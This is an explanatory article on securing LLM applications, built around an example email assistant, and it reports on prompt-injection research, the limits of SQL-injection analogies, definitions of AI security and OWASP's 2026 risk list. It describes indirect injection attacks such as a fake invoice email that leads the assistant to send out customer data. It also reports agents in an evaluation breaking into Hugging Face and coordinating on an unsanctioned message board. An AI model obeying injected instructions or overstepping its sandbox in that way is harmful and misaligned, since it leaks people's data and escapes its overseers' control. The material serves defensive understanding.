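# What "secure AI" means in practice: definitions and the securing of LLM applications in production

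## What is an LLM application, and why is it hard to secure?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents, write code or pick the next step in a task. An LLM application is a product in which ordinary software sends text to such a model and uses its output. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on these systems, distinguishes chatbots, where the user controls all of the model's input, from applications that compose the input themselves and from agents, in which the model chooses a series of actions. Products become harder to secure as they move from chatbots towards agents, because more of the input comes from people other than the user and more happens as a result of that input.

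Companies sell many of these products as secure. How such a product works determines what security they can promise, so it helps to examine one closely.

### An email assistant, step by step

A company might give its customer-support staff an email assistant that reads an employee's inbox, looks up customer records and can send replies. Every request includes instructions from the developer that describe the assistant's purpose, tone and tools. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, and this assistant has `search_inbox`, `look_up_customer` and `send_email`.

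An employee asks the assistant to answer Maria Lopez's question about her delivery. The application joins the developer's instructions and the employee's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model can only produce text, so to search the inbox it writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names `search_inbox` and gives "Maria Lopez" as the search term. Ordinary code recognises the format, runs the search and appends Lopez's email to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a call to `look_up_customer`, and the code appends her record, with her address and order history. On the third run, the model outputs a call to `send_email` with the recipient and message, and the code sends the email from the employee's account.

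Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. By the third run, that context has several authors:

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Can an outsider shape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | The product team | No |
| User message | The employee | Only by tricking the employee into pasting something |
| Retrieved email | Whoever sent it | Entirely |
| Customer record | The company, plus whatever customers typed into its forms | In part |
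| Earlier tool calls | The model, after reading the rest | Indirectly |

Lopez's email is untrusted content, meaning text, an image or a file that an outsider could have written or altered. Her record may also contain untrusted content if customers fill in their own delivery notes.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

Security engineers usually classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Moia and colleagues classify threats to LLM systems the same way. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can see it, and it fails if Lopez's address ends up in a stranger's mailbox. Integrity means that data and actions stay as authorised people intended. A reply that promises a refund nobody approved violates integrity, and so does a summary that turns a complaint into praise. Availability means that the service works when people need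 it. An email that sends the assistant into an endless loop of searches would make the service unavailable for the afternoon.

Which of these failures a team should worry about depends on its threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what must be protected. In a short threat model for the assistant, the attacker might be anyone who knows an employee's email address. This person can send any number of messages with any content, but cannot log in to the company's systems. The team must protect the customer records, the rest of the inbox and the company's name on outgoing mail. This threat model leaves out dishonest employees, stolen laptops and bugs in the libraries the developer installed. Those are real dangers too, since an LLM application is still software. Moia and colleagues cite a case in which ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details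 because of a problem in an open-source component.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. The assistant needs to search mail and send replies, but not to delete mail, export the customer table or change anyone's bank details, so a developer who follows the rule gives it no tools for those jobs. Giving the assistant the employee's own login is easier, but it breaks the rule because the assistant can then do whatever the employee can.

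### Prompt injection

Suppose a stranger sends an email that looks like a note about an overdue invoice but, near the end, asks for the contact details of the ten largest customers to be sent to "the auditor" at an outside address. The employee asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, and the code appends the stranger's email to the context along with the others. The model may write the summary, but it may also call `look_up_customer` and then `send_email`. If it does, the code runs those calls as it runs every tool call, and the stranger gets the contact details without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

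Prompt injection is input that makes the model act against the developer's or user's intent. It is direct when the user types the instruction and indirect when the instruction arrives in untrusted content. The standard example of direct injection is a translation product that puts "translate this into French" in front of whatever the user enters. The user tells the model to ignore those directions and print something silly, and the model prints it.

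The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted the translation example. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form.

Greshake and colleagues built a test application much like the email assistant, with mock tools for reading mail, sending mail and consulting an address book. An email containing instructions made the model forward that email to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it and forward it again. The team also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding text in a web page. In one session, the chatbot persuaded a pretend journalist to reveal a name and then offered a link with the name encoded in it, a breach of confidentiality. In another, it gave false summaries of search results, a failure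 of integrity. The team also described attacks on availability, in which injections corrupt the model's search queries or set it a slow background task. These demonstrations, on models from early 2023, show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

Since then, attackers have gained more places to plant instructions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, listed emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts among the places where its browser agent could encounter hostile instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, so the invoice email is a more realistic threat than a line telling the model to ignore its instructions. SC Media reported that prompt injection still tops the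 2026 list of LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses.

People often confuse prompt injection with a jailbreak, a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the maker's rules are the target. In an indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and the target is the application with everything it can reach. Willison (2025), in the series *Prompt injection*, ties the term to the joining of trusted and untrusted text: where an application does no such joining, there is no prompt injection. (Writers disagree at the edges. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the word for text from a third party, which would exclude the translation example.)

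The difference matters in practice because, Willison warns, a detector trained on jailbreaks may stop the napalm request but let through a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to some address. The second request contains nothing forbidden and is ordinary work when the employee types it, but it is an attack when it arrives in a stranger's email. A filter that checks only the words can't detect the attack, because it depends on who wrote them.

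Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Some products keep their safety rules in the developer instructions, where an injection can override them, and some jailbreak techniques also defeat defences against injection.

### One sequence of tokens

Chat models receive their context with markers that label each part as developer, user or tool text, and their makers train them to give the labels different authority. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label. As Willison explained in 2023, a model's input becomes a list of integers, one for each token, and that list doesn't keep instructions separate from quoted text. The model computes a likely continuation of the whole list, without a step that checks whether an instruction comes from an authorized source.

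This effect can occur without an attacker. In 2024 someone connected a chatbot to the documentation for one of Willison's software tools, asked it the meaning of life and got an answer in the voice of a gerbil. The release notes contained a sample prompt about pretending to be a witty gerbil. The chatbot's search had retrieved that passage as the closest match to the question, and the model followed the prompt.

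*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how a model internally represents text whose role label and wording disagree. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the probes could learn only the label's effect. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation with its labels removed, and again with all of it labelled as user text. Both times, the probes still classified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as the model's reasoning. In a further test, they mostly classified text that sounded like a user as user text, even under a tool label. An email to the email assistant that is phrased like an employee's request may therefore carry an employee's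 authority, whatever label the developer puts on it. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so the finding comes from models that outsiders can inspect, and the strongest commercial models may behave somewhat differently.

Attacks can fail even when the boundary is missing. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from an email-reading assistant. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions that forbade it to reveal credentials or send data out because of anything in an email. This is good evidence that a recent model can resist many attacks, but it is less clear how far the result applies to a support assistant. Irarrázaval's rules could ban disclosing what the attackers wanted, whereas a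 support assistant has to put customer data into emails, so its security depends on which data it sends and to whom.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name because of an older attack. Many applications keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the code behind `look_up_customer` builds its command by pasting a name between quotation marks:

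`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '` + name + `'`

If the name is Lopez, the database returns Lopez's record. If someone enters `'; DROP TABLE customers; --` as the name, the quotation mark ends the text early, and the database runs the next part as a new command, which deletes the customer table. This is called SQL injection. As in the translation example, it happens because the program joined an outsider's text to its own instructions.

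Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The developer writes `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?` and passes the name separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it receives the name, so it treats the name only as a value. Even if the name contains quotation marks or commands, the database just looks for a customer with that name, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

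In 2022 Willison hoped for an LLM equivalent of parameterised queries, with instructions and data submitted as separate parameters. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. Separate fields do not help if the model handles both as text to continue. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture. The email assistant's developer can therefore use a parameterised query to keep a name from becoming a database command, but has no equivalent protection when the assistant passes an email to the model.

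In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C considers it dangerous to compare the two attacks because people who think they are alike will expect a proper fix. David C had noticed security professionals with a background in web applications making this assumption. But an LLM only ever predicts the "next token" and does not distinguish instructions from data. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data more clearly, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

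David C also compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using them on their behalf. Engineers can repair the classical kind, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because the danger of its being fooled is a residual risk, which remains after defences are in place and which someone must accept. A team should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. For the email assistant, that means imagining a stranger who can call `look_up_customer` and `send_email` at will. David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong technology for the job if the company can't accept the risk that remains after its precautions.

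David C's central claim is that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The claim rests on how present models work, so it does not prove that no future model could enforce a boundary. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, still introduced prompt injection as SQL injection with prompts. He and David C agree on the cause and on the lack of a complete fix, but differ over whether the comparison helps newcomers. The history of SQL injection supports at least David C's worry about timing. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few were protected, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

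### Three places to act

Because the model has no enforced boundary inside it, a team building the email assistant can act in three places. The first is the model itself. The team can lower the chance that the invoice email works by choosing a model that resists injected instructions well and writing clear developer instructions for it. The second is the guardrails around the model, which are filters or additional models that check inputs and outputs and block those they classify as bad.

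The third is what the model is allowed to reach. Ordinary code enforces this limit, whatever the model outputs. Red Hat describes such controls as letting the model propose actions while only the surrounding software can authorise them. If the only rule is that the assistant may reply just to the person who wrote in, an attacker who writes in can still receive other customers' data. So while a stranger's email is in the context, `look_up_customer` must also return only that sender's record.

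## What do people mean by "secure AI"?

A company that puts those limits on its email assistant has some reason to call it secure, because a stranger can no longer pull other customers' records out of the database by sending an email. But people also use "secure AI" in several other senses, and an assistant that is secure in one sense can be insecure in another. A government official may mean that spies can't copy the model, and a content moderator may mean that a chatbot won't explain how to build a weapon.

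### Five meanings in use

Security engineers mostly mean protecting an AI system from attackers. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts universally agree AI security is about guarding models against outside threats, such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from). By this definition, the email assistant fails if the fake invoice email makes it send customers' contact details to an outsider, but not if it writes a rude or mistaken reply without an attacker's involvement.

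Companies agree less on whether harmful content is a security matter. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out the networking company's AI Security Framework, which lists 25 categories of harmful content alongside technical attacks. It covers both because attackers combine them, for example by using prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract training data in the same attempt. Under a test of content alone, only the output matters, whoever caused it, so the assistant would fail for insulting Maria Lopez but pass if it politely forwarded her address to a stranger. Other companies treat harmful content as a safety matter. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA groups it with bias and invented facts under safety, and keeps "security" for adversarial threats and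 misuse.

People who work for or advise the laboratories that train the most capable models often use "secure AI" to mean that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are protected from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's permission. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades protection by the attackers it would stop. A laboratory could reach level 3, against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4 in two or three. Level 5, against states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need government help. The company with the email assistant most likely rents its model, so it has no weights to protect. Level 5 protection at its provider would not solve the company's problem, because the model would still read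 the invoice email and might act on it.

Governments often treat secure AI as a matter of national security. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a working group that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) will develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models, the most capable ones. Developers take part voluntarily. In this sense, security would fail if a hostile state stole or sabotaged a powerful model. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries matters little under this definition, even if a stranger can easily fool it.

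"AI security" can also mean using AI to defend other systems. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reported that the same order expands AI-powered security tools across government and critical infrastructure. In this sense, a tool fails when it misses an attack. The email assistant would succeed if it flagged the invoice email as fraud, but it could be good at this and still be open to prompt injection, since it has to read a hostile email to flag it.

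People often combine these meanings. The purposes of the June order, quoted in Lawfare, include hardening information systems against outside threats, protecting American intellectual property from theft and building AI-enabled capabilities. Gekker and colleagues define AI security just as broadly, as whatever arises where cybersecurity and AI meet, including protecting weights, testing whether models make cyberattacks more likely, using AI to build defences and containing malicious agents. They attribute this breadth to changes in the technology. Early work on AI security dealt mainly with inputs that fool a classifier, when models did narrow jobs such as recognising images or detecting fraud.

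The team behind the email assistant can do something about attackers and content. The other three meanings depend mostly on model makers, governments and security vendors. A salesperson may truthfully call the assistant secure because its model comes from a well-guarded laboratory, but the laboratory's security doesn't protect a customer's address.

### Where safety ends and security begins

Most attempts to define secure AI start by separating security from safety. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by whether harm is caused intentionally. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. Security is its ability to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability under intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They count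 both prompt injection and jailbreaks as security problems.

They explain the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short value computed from the message, and Bob computes it again to see whether the two match. This doesn't stop an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs to attach a message authentication code instead, which Eve can't compute because it depends on a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold.

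The same reasoning applies to the email assistant. Suppose one ordinary email in 10,000 makes it send a record to the wrong person. The team may decide that it can catch such mistakes by hand. But an attacker who works out what that email looks like will send only emails like it, and the assistant will fail almost every time. A good score on ordinary mail is therefore evidence about accidents but not much evidence about attacks. This is the best argument for considering intent, whatever terms a team uses.

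An older engineering convention distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. In Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. Because threat modelling protects a system from the outside world, Khlaaf argues that it may be the wrong tool for finding the harms a model itself does to people, and prefers the hazard assessments that engineers use for safety-critical systems. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, accepts the same two directions but stresses that they form a loop. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, turning a security event into a safety accident, and a remote diagnostic link added for safety can give an attacker a way in.

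*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) contrasts safety and security by what a system is measured against, how much of it is examined and when the work can stop. Safety is measured against what society tolerates. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by current social values. Security is measured against a policy written by the system's owner, which divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. Safety covers the whole system, including the people who use it and the misuse a designer could foresee, while security applies at the boundaries the policy draws, often around one component. Safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no such stopping point,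 so the owner has to choose the criteria for stopping.

Singhal uses these contrasts to argue that much of what AI developers call safety is really security. Singhal criticizes frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets capability thresholds for its own models and commits to safeguards once a model crosses one. The developer also draws the boundary around the model and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Singhal accepts that such measures can reduce real risks, but denies that they show the remaining risk is acceptable to anyone other than the developer.

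This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions used. Much of what these frameworks guard against is a model undermining human control, which Lin and colleagues would call a safety problem because it comes from a misaligned objective rather than an attacker. Singhal's point about who sets the standard holds under either definition, and it also applies to ordinary products. The team behind the email assistant might enforce its policy perfectly, but customers, who never saw that policy, might still object to a model reading their complaints at all.

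Chang and colleagues add accountability. Cisco's definition of AI security begins with "ensuring AI accountability" and also covers unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity across a system's whole life. They include accountability because agents act with permissions that belong to people, so people must be able to see, audit and control what the agents do. An email assistant that kept no record of what it sent would fall short of this definition even if it had leaked nothing. If a customer's address did leak, the company couldn't tell whether an employee, the model or a stranger's email had caused the leak.

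Zhao notes that the information security standard ISO/IEC 27000 already mentions accountability as a further property that security may include, so Cisco gives more prominence to an existing optional element. Cisco's definition doesn't mention confidentiality, although Chang and colleagues name it among the principles they draw on, so readers have to assume that "unauthorized use" covers a leaked address.

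### Cases that straddle the line

The proposals differ on ordinary cases. The table applies the tests of intent, direction and owner's policy to four things that could go wrong with the email assistant.

| Case | Intent of the cause | Direction of harm | Owner's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice email makes the assistant send out customers' details | Security | Security, then safety once customers suffer | Security, if a rule forbids the email |
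| The assistant confuses two customers named Lopez and sends one the other's record | Safety | Safety | Security, if a rule forbids the email |
| A help page contains an old sample prompt, and the model obeys it | Safety | Security | Depends on what the model then does |
| An employee jailbreaks the assistant and sends a customer abuse | Security | Both | Security, if a rule forbids abuse |

The first two cases are the same for the customer whose record gets out, and limiting `look_up_customer` to the sender's own record stops both the attack and the mix-up. A company that sorts problems strictly by intent might assign the two cases to different teams, neither of which has enough reason to build that limit.

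Defining security by intent also gives an odd result for some failures that most people call security failures. For instance, the leak of ChatGPT users' payment details came from a bug, with no attacker involved. Lin and colleagues' definitions would make it a safety problem, yet few security teams would hand it to someone else. The chatbot that answered in the voice of a gerbil is a similar case, because the mechanism was that of prompt injection but there was no attacker.

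A different weakness of the policy test is that a company could reduce its count of breaches by writing fewer rules. If the team never wrote a rule about who may receive customer data, the assistant enters no unauthorised state when it sends the data to a stranger, so strictly speaking there is no breach.

Experts disagree about whether jailbreaks are a security or a safety issue. Lin and colleagues class them as security because the user intends to get around the rules. Axios reported that some people with a broad view of safety class them as safety, alongside deepfakes and biased decisions.

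In a harder case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number at roughly 700 agents, which should have had no contact with one another.

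For Hugging Face, the break-in was plainly a security failure, since outsiders got into its systems. The test of intent doesn't clearly classify it as one. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as adversaries, all of which are people or groups of people. If an AI agent can't be an adversary, the break-in was an unintended outcome of someone else's system, and Hugging Face suffered a safety incident. If an AI agent can be an adversary, then a model that pursues the wrong objective is an attacker, and much of what Lin and colleagues classify as safety becomes security.

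Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm works better here. OpenAI had a safety failure because its system harmed its surroundings, and Hugging Face had a security failure because its surroundings harmed its system. Under the owner's policy, OpenAI also had a security failure, because its agents crossed a boundary that was supposed to isolate them. Cisco's accountability requirement is relevant to the aftermath, when investigators had to reconstruct the agents' behaviour. For any incident report, Singhal advises asking who decided, as well as what the model did. Here, that would lead to the people who designed the evaluation and its isolation.

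So whether an incident is a safety or a security failure depends on which system and which party you mean. The email assistant is a smaller example. When it forwards Lopez's record, the company has suffered an attack, and its product has harmed Lopez.

### What experts in the field would do first

Gekker and colleagues tried to find out which problems the field should work on, and the muddle over words was one of the candidates. They invited 30 experts to early interviews, and five took part. Those conversations produced a list of about 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then extended the list and rated each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each would take, and researchers counted the efforts already under way. Cost-effectiveness came from a formula:

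$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The "+1" stands for the new project, which shares the credit equally with existing ones. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging. One expert's 5 therefore counts as much as ten experts' 4s, and a few enthusiastic experts can greatly raise a project's average.

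The most important project was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, followed by sharing threat and incident information, and then permission frameworks for AI agents. The most cost-effective project was a public hub of security resources, followed by specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and playbooks for responding to incidents.

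A standard vocabulary for AI security ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness. It was tenth by raw score because the published list leaves out auditing protocols, which scored higher and also appear on the importance list. The experts seem to have regarded clearer terms as cheap more than urgent. Terminology scored 0.51 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.18 for the deterrence strategy, but 15.20 for importance, compared with 46.89. The exact rank means little because there were so few raters and the two projects just above terminology scored 0.54 and 0.53.

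The rankings also reflect one community's idea of security. The paper is mainly about frontier AI, and several of the ten projects ranked most important protect the laboratories' own assets, for example with hardware modules to hold model weights. Only the permission frameworks, and to some extent risk management for agents, would be of much help to a company with an email assistant.

Some of the paper's authors disclose that they would profit if readers followed its advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing to AI laboratories and governments, and two of those are co-founders with shares in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method or the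 recommendations favoured these interests. That is reasonable, but the high rankings of red-teaming and agent oversight still deserve some caution. The finding on terminology is less likely to be biased, because none of the declared interests concerns defining terms.

Gekker and colleagues describe a problem similar to the one the five meanings suggest. "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from cyber threats or how advanced AI affects national security, and funders, researchers and officials may not notice that they are discussing different things. Gekker and colleagues propose remedies that include a glossary listing rival definitions side by side and surveys of how people use the words.

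### Names that change with politics

Governments have also been changing the vocabulary for their own reasons. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, to evaluate the risks of frontier models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and focused its work on national security and criminal misuse.

Zhao cites the change as proof that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English, while Singhal cites it as an open admission that a shift from safety to security had already happened. Axios reported it in the context of a Paris summit earlier that month, where Britain and the United States declined to sign an international declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, and Vice President JD Vance put growth ahead of safety regulation. The experts Axios spoke to worried that a narrower remit would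 exclude ethical concerns such as bias. Some of the old work seemed to continue, including efforts to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material, so a new name is weak evidence of what an institution has stopped doing.

The American change was to the term "AI" itself. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

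*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that, for now, the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so the email assistant is a Super Intelligence system. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Depending on the writer, "secure superintelligence" could now describe a well-built customer-support product or the control of a machine more capable than any person.

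The change soon reached the documents that security teams use. On 20 October 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, renamed its project to adapt its general security controls to AI from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). The new title drops "Securing" as well as "AI", though the project still aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST did not change earlier documents, so a team looking for guidance has to search under both names.

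Other bodies have not followed. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites. A company that sells the same assistant to a federal agency and a California state agency may have to use different terms to describe it to each.

### Whether to pin the words down

Some practitioners prefer loose definitions. Chris Sestito, who founded the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions could backfire, and that people shouldn't be flippant about assigning one problem to bias and another to content. One incident often belongs under several headings, which gives his view some support, though a broad term also suits his company's business. Gekker and colleagues want clearer language, but they also warn against standardising too early. They point out that some disputes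 over words are really disputes about goals, which a glossary can record but not settle.

The reply is that unclear terms make it unclear who is responsible for a risk. Zhao makes this argument about Chinese, in which engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Once a word is used in forms, checklists and databases, a mistake in it can become an error in "responsibility assignment". In Zhao's example, a self-driving car's makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker who bypasses the check on software updates could change how the car perceives the road and invalidate their argument. But if the review documents simply call this an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may only ask whether the list of hazards is complete, and never request a threat model or evidence about the update check. Khlaaf makes the related point that customers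 and regulators may get a "false sense of safety" when a developer borrows an established term without doing the work it implies.

Something similar could easily happen with the email assistant. One group might check the tone of its replies while another checks logins and the network, and both might tick a box marked "AI safety and security" without testing what the assistant does with the invoice email.

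Sestito and Zhao disagree less than it seems. Sestito objects to putting a problem in one category and forgetting the others, and Zhao wants engineers to separate the two concepts so they can study how one kind of failure leads to the other. A company can get most of the benefit without settling the definitions. It can write down a failure, such as one customer's record reaching another person, and make a named employee responsible for it whether the cause is an attacker, a bug or the model's mistake. That employee still has to test the assistant with both ordinary emails and emails written to make it fail.

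## Which failures occur in production?

Knowing which failures happen in real products helps a team decide what to test for first in its email assistant. The best-known ranking is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone, but the August 2026 edition also uses several thousand incident records. The records and the practitioners' judgement differ on the risk at the top of the list.

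### The ten risks

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against the developer's or user's intent |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal, financial or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or library from outside the company is compromised |
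| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes a model's behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone clone the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A false but credible output influences a person, a workflow or an agent |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain instructions, tool descriptions or policies meant only for the model |
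| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in search by meaning leak documents or return planted ones |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

The ninth risk concerns embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that an application can find related text. SC Media notes that if several customers share one index of embeddings, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents even if the login system works.

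Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, which sells software security tools, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Limiting the number of requests is therefore no longer enough to control costs.

Improper output handling fell furthest in OWASP's ranking, although OWASP broadened the category. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, it now covers programs that automatically load images or links from a model's output, because loading them can send data outside the company. Invicti says the category fell because the other risks became more urgent.

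The list covers the model as a component of an application. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which have tools and memory and can trigger further events. Both lists apply to an email assistant that can send mail.

### Votes and records

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the method to ReversingLabs. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort, so the other 1,075, about 14%, did not affect the ranking.

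The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders explained that the list is a product of consensus, and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of people. They consider one quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely.

Practitioners' rankings closely match the incident data on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The two differ most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but it would not make the top ten on incidents alone. They rank misinformation near the bottom, although it is near the top in the incident data.

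OWASP can't have reached its ranking by averaging positions. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so its average would be

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

Sensitive information disclosure would score 2 and take first place if both sources put it second. OWASP may have kept prompt injection first by combining something finer than positions, such as shares of the vote, or by making an allowance for its low count. ReversingLabs reports that the three-to-one balance determines every final position, which suggests the first possibility. Invicti suggests the second, since it names OWASP's explanation of the low count as the main reason prompt injection stays on top.

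The word "incident" can also mean different things. A vulnerability database lists flaws found in a product, often before anyone exploited them, while a database of harms lists events. A separate public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, covers real breaches, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and the findings of hired testers. Its sources include one entry for each type of attack that a scanning tool can try. A count from such a collection measures what people have reported or shown to be possible, which may differ a good deal from what has happened to customers.

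### Mostly ordinary software flaws

Two studies looked more closely at the flaws that developers report in open-source software, the publicly available code that companies use to build much of their own products.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched security advisories on GitHub for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 published between January 2025 and January 2026. About two thirds were rated high or critical in severity, and about four in five already had a fix.

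Each advisory lists the type of coding error from a standard catalogue. The most common was code injection (24 cases), in which a program runs an outsider's text as code. Command injection and unsafe deserialization followed with 22 each. Deserialization rebuilds a program's data from a stored file, and it is unsafe if a doctored file can run commands while the program opens it. The researchers found no new class of coding error specific to LLMs.

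That finding partly reflects how advisories classify errors. People who write them choose from a list of mostly conventional errors, so they will tend to put a new kind of problem in an existing category. The advisories also have no field to record that a model was involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to find out which ones had much to do with LLMs.

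To see what the catalogue missed, two researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with the risks in OWASP's 2025 list. Each advisory could have several labels. The supply chain label applied to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20, prompt injection to 18, sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption to 17 each, and misinformation to none.

Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, often because one weakness led to the next. In one case, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments of a tool call, and the application passed them unchecked to a program that could execute commands. The coding error is ordinary command injection, which a developer could fix without changing the model. But a reviewer who treats the model's output as trusted internal data might never look for it.

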